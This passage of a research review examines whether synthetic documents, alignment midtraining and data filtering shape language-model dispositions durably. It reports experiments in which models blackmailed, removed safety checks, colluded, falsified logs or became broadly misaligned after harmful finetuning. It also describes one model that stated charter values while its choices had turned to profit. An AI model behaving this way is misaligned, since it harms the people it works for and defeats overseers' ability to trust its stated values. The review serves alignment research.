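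Deeper change can also weaken a model's ability to tell truth from fiction. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts or an invented river were real or fictional. The model with the tags kept most of its ability to tell the difference, while models with ordinary SDF lost much of it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found something similar with its probe. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the scores of plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false facts. Training on ordinary dialogue didn't change the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood can't be the only cause.

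### Traces of narrow training

Even a belief that survives challenge may not be represented in the model the way ordinary knowledge is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models finetuned on narrow subjects, 20 of them by SDF. The researchers ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, then averaged the differences between their internal activations on the first five tokens.

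This average difference revealed the training subject, which it should not have done if the training had changed only what the model knows about, say, cakes. When the researchers translated the difference into words for a model trained on false baking facts, they got "culinary". They also amplified the difference and added it back into a model trained on risky financial advice. When they asked that model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

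An AI agent used this information to try to work out what each model had trained on, and it identified the general aim for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models, with 50 prompts to use, identified it for 39 percent.

The traces seem to be a kind of overfitting. When every training document concerns one subject, a model can predict them better by always leaning towards that subject. The researchers tested this by resetting the activity along the trace to its original value. All three models they tried then predicted the training documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

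Unrelated text already had a large weakening effect at one web page for every ten synthetic documents. At one web page per synthetic document, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The implanted belief also weakened in the smallest Llama model, and less so in the other two models. Using fewer synthetic documents weakened the belief too. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace.

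A trace shows that training added something that is active everywhere, whether relevant or not, and that the trace and the belief can be partly separated. It isn't evidence that the old belief survives. When training targets a disposition, a trace could distort test results. A model with a constant tendency to write about AI ethics might do well on questions about AI ethics for that reason alone. A developer can guard against this by mixing ordinary text into the training data and by testing the model on tasks where nothing in the prompt suggests ethics.

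### Changed opinions and unchanged behaviour

A model can also take in new content without acting on it. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models finetuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions on these subjects, but didn't change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

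Finetuning models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers most on direct political questions and less on more distant ones, but it still influenced their behaviour on a task that measured gender bias. The paper concludes that opinions stated in conversation carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts.

This is compatible with the baking results. A model trained to treat 450°F as the right temperature for cakes only has to use that number when it writes code for an oven. A model trained on documents about factory farm conditions also has to infer how it should act on that information, and the documents apparently didn't supply that inference. The two kinds of training also used different subjects and tests, so the format may not explain the whole difference in results.

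Counterexample documents show an AI acting, so they have a better chance of replacing the old tendency than the documents about factory farming did. Documents that only describe an AI's values are more like the ones that failed.

### One character or every character

Facts and dispositions also differ in whether they depend on the speaker. If cakes bake at 450°F, that is true whoever is speaking, so a model can use the fact in any role and, as it turned out, in any of five languages. A disposition such as honesty belongs to a particular character, so changing the character's name is an especially useful test of it.

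As the first section described, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in the cancer-research scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. In the formula at the start of this section, the name "Claude" raised m(x), and without it the model relied more on q_old. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and stopped acting as the character that safety training had shaped.

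This is good evidence that training can cover a tendency, but that training was mostly ordinary chat, not added documents. Documents might do better, because they can describe AIs in general. Kutasov and colleagues' first stories were meant to do this, and misbehaviour then fell, which fits a change in q_old. Running the name test before and after training on the stories would show whether the gap between Claude and the other names narrowed.

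Documents about Claude left a different kind of gap, in which the model answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't fully attached itself to the Claude character. It had learned about Claude somewhat as it might learn about a public figure. Another possible reason is that the word "you" triggers habits from chat training, such as caution about claiming opinions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same gap despite behaving far better than earlier models, so incomplete attachment to the character doesn't always produce bad behaviour in the situations that developers test.

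### What deletion would change

Deleting offending documents before training lowers q_old itself, so it should improve behaviour most where added text has the least influence. If a model had never read about treacherous AIs, its good behaviour should depend less on being called Claude, and it should be less likely to revert to the old tendency when a user argues with it or the setting changes. Deletion also adds no narrow set of documents, so it shouldn't leave the kind of trace that finetuning leaves.

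Deletion can't be expected to make the model adopt a particular character, since that depends on text that describes who the assistant is. It also wouldn't make the model act on its stated values, because deletion teaches neither the values nor the conduct. The model would still follow its context, as the filtered biology models did. If a prompt describes a ruthless AI and asks the model to continue, the model can build that character from training text about ruthless people. For the same reason, q_old wouldn't fall to zero.

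A rough comparison of Tice and colleagues' matched models gives modest evidence against covering. With their good documents included, filtering removed fewer percentage points of bad answers on questions the documents didn't address than on questions they did, although filtering alone had removed more. If the documents had only covered the old tendency, it should have shown through most on the questions they didn't address, and filtering should have helped most there. However, the differences are small, and a cover broad enough to include the test's two-option format would have produced the same result.

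## Does the change survive later training and reach realistic tasks?

The effect of added documents often survives later training that is consistent with them, and sometimes survives training on unrelated subjects. A small number of opposing examples can reverse it. There is less evidence that the effect reaches realistic tasks. When OpenAI trained a model on good documents and then trained it to reason, the documents had an effect on questions that resembled them, but no average effect when the model used tools. Nearly all of this evidence concerns added text, because few researchers have run the same tests on filtered models.

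### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect late changes to wear off. The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A suitable program can use the model's predictions to store a text x in about

−log₂ P(x)

bits, where P(x) is the probability the model gives to the text. A token that the model expected with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token it expected with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that has learned a dataset well can therefore compress it well, and if the compressed size grows, the model is forgetting the data.

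Suppose a model has trained on a very large pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset, and someone then trains it on something else. According to the paper, the normalized compression rate for each dataset changes inversely with the dataset's size:

(change for the small dataset) / (change for the large one) ≈ (size of the large one) / (size of the small one)

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model forgets the alignment data about 1,000 times faster. Informally, this is because a model has limited capacity, and patterns that recur throughout the large dataset save the most bits. Patterns found only in the small dataset save few, so the model loses them first when further training changes its parameters. The paper calls this tendency to revert to the larger dataset "elasticity".

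In the paper's experiments, the effect appeared in every setting tested and grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The derivation depends on an assumption about what the paper calls the mass distribution, whose exact form still needs empirical study. Cost also kept the researchers from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

If the argument is right, deletion should last longer than late addition. Good documents added at the end are a small dataset, so further training should pull the model back towards the rest of the corpus. Deletion changes the large dataset, leaving less of the old content to return to. Documents spread through pretraining should fall in between because they are part of the large dataset but may be only 1 percent of it. These predictions go beyond what the theory's experiments covered. A model could also forget the wording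 of documents, and compress them less well, while keeping the disposition they taught.

One result from Tice and colleagues fits the prediction. During post-training, the misalignment rate rose much more in the model that got its good documents last than in the model that had them throughout. But the model that got them last also started with a rate near zero, so it had more room to rise.

### Harmless and harmful finetuning

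Tice and colleagues then tested elasticity more directly by training their finished models further on harmless data. This data contained 728 million tokens in about 1.86 million conversations, made up of Python programming examples and the multiple-choice questions from midtraining, rewritten as chat. Companies often finetune models this way to improve their skills, and other researchers have found that it can accidentally weaken safety training.

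The misalignment rates stayed close to where post-training had left them, whatever text the models had pretrained on. Tice and colleagues report no elasticity in this setting and conclude that the benefit of the good documents is robust to harmless finetuning.

The first conclusion rests mainly on the model trained on the untouched corpus. Post-training had lowered its rate from 45 percent to about 35, so a return to its pretraining habits would have been visible. The model with good documents throughout went from 9 percent before post-training to 13 percent after it without a system instruction. Returning to its pretrained state would have improved its rate slightly, so the test could hardly have detected elasticity. The second conclusion is safer, but nothing in the Python or the multiple-choice questions was likely to change the models' predictions of how an AI would behave. The questions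 also gave the models further training in the test's own format.

Harmful finetuning gave a very different result. Tice and colleagues took four of their models, trained on untouched text, filtered text, text with added good documents and text with added bad documents. They finetuned these models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, in separate runs. They then asked open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

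All four models became broadly misaligned after training on any of the three datasets, and no pretraining condition did consistently better than the others. After training on the financial advice dataset, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship as the fastest way to unify the world. The rates of misaligned answers on the two-option questions also rose substantially. The five billion tokens of these documents had improved the model's default conduct but did not make it more resistant to later training.

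### A larger model with reasoning training

The models in that study were small and couldn't carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The team made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same amount of bad documents, while the third skipped this stage.

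The team then trained all three models to reason, first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. They left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The three models did about equally well on tests of science and programming, so differences in ability don't explain the results below.

The tests fell into three groups, each less like the documents than the one before. On the two-option questions by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on good documents chose the good action most often, followed by the model trained on no documents and then the model trained on bad documents, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the good action far more often than the small models had. The gaps were smaller still on the questions for which Tice and colleagues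 had written no documents.

The second group contained seven chat tests covering compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, blackmail, removal of safety checks, and other misbehaviour. On five of the seven, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. The good documents led to better scores on blackmail but worse scores on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

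However, models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high on every chat test as models trained on neither, and much higher on the blackmail and well-being tests. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may help by making the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. If so, part of the benefit that Tice and colleagues found may also have come from the descriptions of the dilemmas rather than the good examples.

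The third group tested the models as agents. Some tasks gave the model a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others were programming problems that the model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on the good documents had the best results on tests of collusion between agents and falsifying logs, and the worst on a test of checking long documents. Averaged over the tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

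This is probably the most important negative result for adding documents, because it used realistic tests and a production-like training process. But it is preliminary and covers only one kind of document. The team tested only one amount of documents, added them at only one point in training, and mixed no ordinary text into that stage. It acknowledges that 340 million tokens might be too few, that the effect might last longer if the documents were added earlier, and that documents about a model's own rules might work better than fictional scenarios. The documents may also have made the models better at detecting tests, which could raise scores without improving behavior.

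Leaving out safety training also makes the comparison cleaner than it would be in practice. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the scores on every chat test except blackmail, and had more effect than the documents. A normal product would then go through safety training, and we can't tell from these models whether the documents would have helped that training.

### Charter or profit

Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later training leaves the reason for a behaviour unclear or points slightly the other way. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. A clerk can follow a charter or pick the cheapest crew.

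Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it has enough skill, has completed fewer than three voyages that week and holds any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew with the longest wait since its last voyage, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry number. Cost is not a factor in the charter, so the researchers could adjust the prices to make the two approaches give the same result or different results.

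Each base model first trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or ordinary text alone. It then trained on 100 million tokens of general assistant conversations and 8,192 examples of the task. In the ambiguous version of these examples, following the charter always led to the same crew as choosing the lowest price. The test used voyages where the two rules led to different crews.

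The table gives the percentage of test voyages on which GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew. Each of the last two columns shows the result of replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with ones that favour one side.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2 percent favour profit | 2 percent favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90 | 13 | 92 |
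| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89 | 17 | 94 |
| Ordinary text only | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 5 | 0 | 38 |

The first column is good evidence that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The three models midtrained on 190 million tokens or on ordinary text were later trained on identical examples, yet their rates in that column ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Most of that difference disappears in the second column. Midtraining on the charter multiplied the odds of following it by about 15 when the examples were ambiguous, but by only about 3 when 164 of them favoured profit. Using five times as many charter tokens helped very little.

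The effect of the profit documents lasted somewhat better. After 164 examples favouring the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Baines and colleagues found significant resistance to opposing examples only in this case. The model trained on ordinary text also tended to choose the cheaper crew on ambiguous examples, so the effect of the profit documents may have lasted longer because they matched an existing tendency.

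The opposing examples were stronger evidence than their two percent share suggests. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so only these 164 distinguished between the two, and they all favored the same one. They also came last and had the same form as the test. Seen this way, the reversal resembles the one that Paulo and colleagues produced with about 295 examples of bad career advice.

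A further experiment limits that defence. Its finetuning examples were 80 percent ambiguous, 10 percent in favour of the charter and 10 percent in favour of profit, so overall they favoured neither side. A strong preference left by midtraining should have decided the outcome, but most of the effect of both sets of documents disappeared.

The paper gives the size of the opposing data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens in different places. There were 164 examples of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, which should total between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. But the model trained only on the answers, which made up about 2 percent of each example, or perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 tokens altogether. The number of examples is therefore safer to quote than the number of tokens. The figure of 190 million tokens for the documents counts repeats, since the model saw 47.5 million tokens four times each.

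### What the model says and what it does

After the 164 examples had reversed its choices, the charter-trained model still talked as if it followed the charter. It answered questions about the seven rules as well as the model given only ambiguous examples did, recited as many of them when asked how it would choose a crew, and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the change in its choices.

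The new behaviour also depended on price. On average, the charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. When the researchers fixed this ratio at different values, the charter-trained model with ambiguous examples followed the charter about equally often at every ratio. After the 164 examples, it followed the charter less often as the charter's crew became relatively more expensive. By analogy, a test with weak temptations could overstate how well a disposition has survived.

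Reinforcement learning produced a similar gap between knowledge and action. The experiment needed a model that could reason, so the team measured how midtraining changed the parameters of a 26-billion-parameter base model and added the same changes to the released assistant version. They then rewarded the assistant for correct choices on ambiguous voyages. When it answered without reasoning first, the model with the charter documents followed the charter only about 8 percentage points more often than the comparison model, and both tended to choose the cheapest crew after training.

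When the model reasoned in writing, the charter documents gave a moderate improvement before reinforcement learning, and this improvement shrank slightly during training. The model still knew the charter afterward but no longer relied on it for the final decision. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest one anyway.

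### Rules that later training never demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation, so they hope that training on documents will give a model a disposition that holds in the situations post-training leaves out. To test this, Baines and colleagues made every finetuning example follow the charter, but only five of its seven rules ever affected the outcome. The other two, the weekly limit and the rule about deferrals, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

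All the models learned the five demonstrated rules with or without the documents, so midtraining made no difference on those rules. On voyages decided by one of the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19 to 53 percent and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 26 to 37 percent. The gain for GLM-4.5-Air, the larger model, is substantial, but not enough to rely on if the undemonstrated rule is important.

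Part of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. About half of the charter documents followed a specific case to its decision, and the rest discussed the rules in general terms. The team replaced all the worked examples with general discussion for a 12-billion-parameter model and finetuned it on ambiguous voyages. It followed the charter on 37 percent of the test voyages, compared with 65 percent with the usual documents and 22 percent with ordinary text. Removing the examples for just the two undemonstrated rules also reduced the benefit for those rules in the two larger models. This is awkward for developers, who would most like documents to teach the conduct that is hardest to demonstrate.

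Forgetting was clearer in a second invented setting. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons and a truth value can be "Perhaps". After midtraining and general assistant training, they finetuned models on solutions that used four Python 4 rules and omitted four others. The next table gives the percentage of test problems on which each model used the omitted rules. Larger models had trained on more documents, up to 49.5 million tokens seen four times.

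| Model size | Before finetuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 48 | 25 | 9 |
| 31 billion | 60 | 59 | 24 |
| 110 billion | 75 | 68 | 50 |

The models used the omitted rules less and less, even though the examples didn't contradict them. The pattern looks like elasticity, except that the largest model retained the rules best. That comparison is confounded because the largest model was also trained on the most documents. When every model got the same 40 million tokens, counting repeats, use of the omitted rules fell to 8 percent in the smallest model, 26 percent in the middle one and 11 percent in the largest. Forgetting may not be the only cause, since a model trained on many solutions that lack a certain feature may learn to write code without it.

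Baines and colleagues ran most conditions once, used invented settings and expect that companies have better methods. Their charter is also an arbitrary procedure, whereas a value such as honesty is connected to much else a model has learned and may be harder to remove. They conclude that adding documents can improve a good post-training process but doesn't repair a faulty one. Their results support this fairly well, at least for arbitrary rules.

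### Compassion for animals

Later, unrelated training removed the advantage of added documents in an experiment on animal welfare. *Alignment midtraining for animals* used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. One copy trained on roughly 2,500 to 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that link helpful AI systems with concern for animals. Another copy trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

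The researchers tested both copies on 26 questions about subjects such as farming, city planning and unfamiliar species. Another model judged whether each answer showed qualities such as attention to suffering and openness about trade-offs. The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary assistant conversations unrelated to animals. The scores are percentages.

| Stage | Documents | Questions and answers |
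|---|---|---|
| After the animal-welfare training | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The document-trained copy of the model learned from every word of the documents, about 5.12 million tokens, while the conversation-trained copy learned only from the answers, about 0.19 million. The first copy had about 27 times as much relevant text, so the first row doesn't show that documents teach better than conversations. This imbalance doesn't affect the comparison between rows, where the document-trained copy lost 29 points after training on 2,500 ordinary examples.

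The gap disappeared partly because the second copy's score rose by 11 points during the ordinary training. General practice at answering questions evidently raises scores on this test, so the final scores are weak evidence of how much compassion remained in either model.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that the order of training may explain why its results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues. Tice and colleagues added documents to a base model before making it an assistant, while the animal study added them to a finished assistant. That is plausible, but the amount of added training data also differed about a thousandfold, and the animal study trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. However, one difference in the animal study remained after ordinary finetuning. Models trained on the animal documents still showed more compassion towards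 people than models trained on documents about urban density. Whether the effect faded therefore depended partly on what the researchers measured and which models they compared.

### Model Spec Midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues, provides the strongest published evidence that documents can steer later training. The model first trains on documents about the developer's specification, then on example conversations that follow it. The documents are meant to affect what the model learns from the examples.

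Baines and colleagues repeated two of the experiments. The first measured agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes a harmful action to reach a goal. The table gives the original misalignment rates, in percent, for two models with 32 billion parameters.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant training | 68 | 54 |
| Examples that follow the specification | 48 | 14 |
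| Documents, then the same examples | 5 | 7 |

For Qwen2.5, the documents turned a modest improvement into a very large one. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures, including 3 percent for Qwen2.5 with both stages. For Qwen3, the examples alone produced most of the improvement, and in the retest, adding the documents lowered the figure only from 14 to 11 percent.

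They then replaced some of the good examples with ones that violated the specification. With 2 percent of the examples replaced, Qwen2.5's rate rose from 6 to 31 percent with the documents, and from 44 to 65 percent without them. The documents still halved the rate, but they didn't make the model less sensitive to bad examples, which added at least as many points with the documents as without. At 20 percent, the model with the documents reached 67 percent, the rate for ordinary assistant training. Qwen3 was more resistant and reached that point only when 80 percent of the examples were bad.

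The original paper reported more resistance to bad examples than Baines and colleagues found. They say its graph for Qwen2.5 starts at about 50 percent with the documents and 70 percent without them, although another graph in the same paper gives 5 and 48 percent for what should be the same conditions. A curve that starts near the worst level has little room to rise, so the documents would look more protective than they were. Baines and colleagues also had to write their own bad examples, which could explain part of the disagreement.

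The second experiment more directly tested the central claim that the documents steer what a model learns from the example conversations. The conversations all favoured cream cheese, but one set of documents connected this preference with affordability and another connected it with America. If the claim is right, the same conversations should make one model value affordable things more and the other value American things more.

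A higher score after both stages isn't enough to prove this, because documents that praise America could make a model more pro-American by themselves. Baines and colleagues therefore measured the interaction. If T is the strength of a value, D stands for the documents and E for the examples, steering requires

T(D and E) − T(E only) − T(D only) + T(neither) > 0

Twelve tests, one for each combination of six models and two values, measured whether the documents make a larger difference when the examples follow them. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no significant effect. Llama had the strongest effect for America and Mistral Nemo had the strongest for affordability, but neither showed an effect for the other value. In three of the six models, the America documents produced more pro-American answers without the cream-cheese examples than with them.

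Documents can therefore steer later learning in some models, but developers can't yet predict in which models this will happen. The practical case for the method depends more on the agentic results, because a fall from 48 to 5 percent is valuable whether the documents steered the later training or added their own effect to it.

### Reconciling the results

The table compares the main tests. "Near" means the test resembled the documents or the later examples, and "far" means it used a different kind of task.

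| Study | Model | Dose | Later training | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens | Post-training, then 728 million harmless tokens | Near | Most of the benefit remained |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens | Harmful advice | Far | No consistent protection |
| OpenAI | o4-mini-sized | 340 million tokens | Reasoning training, no safety training | Near | Expected order, small gaps |
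| OpenAI | o4-mini-sized | 340 million tokens | The same | Far | No consistent difference in chat, none on average for agents |
| Baines and colleagues | 110 billion | 190 million tokens | Ambiguous examples | Near | 90 percent followed the charter, against 37 without documents |
| Baines and colleagues | 110 billion | 190 million tokens | The same, with 164 opposing examples | Near | 13 percent, against 5 |
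| Baines and colleagues | 110 billion | 190 million tokens | Examples of five rules out of seven | Near, on the other two rules | 53 percent, against 19 |
| Baines and colleagues | 26 billion | 190 million tokens | Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | Near | About 8 points above the comparison model |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 8 billion | 5.12 million tokens | 5,000 unrelated examples | Far | 52 percent, against 52 |
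| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 32 billion | Specification documents | Examples that agree | Far | 5 and 7 percent misaligned, against 48 and 14 |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Undisclosed | Constitution documents | Reinforcement learning that rewards harmlessness | Far | Advantage persisted |

The content of the later training explains much of the pattern. In the last two rows, later training encouraged the same behavior as the documents, and the benefit carried over to tests with realistic temptations. When later training opposed the documents, even slightly, the documents gave little or no protection. *Constitutional Midtraining*, by Cho and colleagues, reportedly found the same weakness when a model had to resist pressure or conflict.

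Whether the effect survives training on unrelated subjects seems to depend on the test. In both studies that used the two-option questions, the documents still affected answers after that training, but the effect mostly disappeared on more distant tests. Training on more documents may help, since the animal-welfare set came to only 5 million tokens, but OpenAI's 340 million tokens didn't produce a consistent effect either.

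The hardest conflict to explain is between OpenAI's results and those of Kutasov and colleagues, because both groups trained models on similar amounts of text and tested them in realistic situations that tempted them to misbehave. The results agree on one test, in which OpenAI's model trained on good documents also blackmailed less than the models trained on bad documents or none. But the studies differ in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the character and values of Claude, and later training taught the model to act as Claude. OpenAI's documents described assorted fictional AIs, and nothing afterwards connected those AIs with the model's own role. This difference is a reasonable explanation for the conflict, but neither company has tested it by swapping the documents.

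### Filtered models under later training

Only Tice and colleagues put a filtered model through some of these tests. After the same post-training as the others, it kept a small advantage over the untouched model. They report that models stayed stable under harmless finetuning regardless of pretraining mix, which presumably includes the filtered text. Like the other models, the filtered model became broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice. In one answer after training on bad medical advice, it said that men should hold most decision-making power and that everyone should have to follow traditional gender roles.

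That last result is evidence against a simple argument for deletion. If a model behaved badly after harmful finetuning because it was reverting to what it had learned from stories about treacherous AIs, removing those stories should have helped. The filter had removed nearly all of them, but the model could still learn from text about reckless or domineering people. Deletion may still protect against a slower drift under ordinary training, as elasticity would predict.

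No one has put a filtered model through OpenAI's reasoning training and agentic tests, the 164 opposing examples, or the specification experiments. The effects of filtering lasted in O'Brien and colleagues' biology models, but that result doesn't substitute for these experiments, because it involved facts the models lacked rather than a choice between two motives they already knew.
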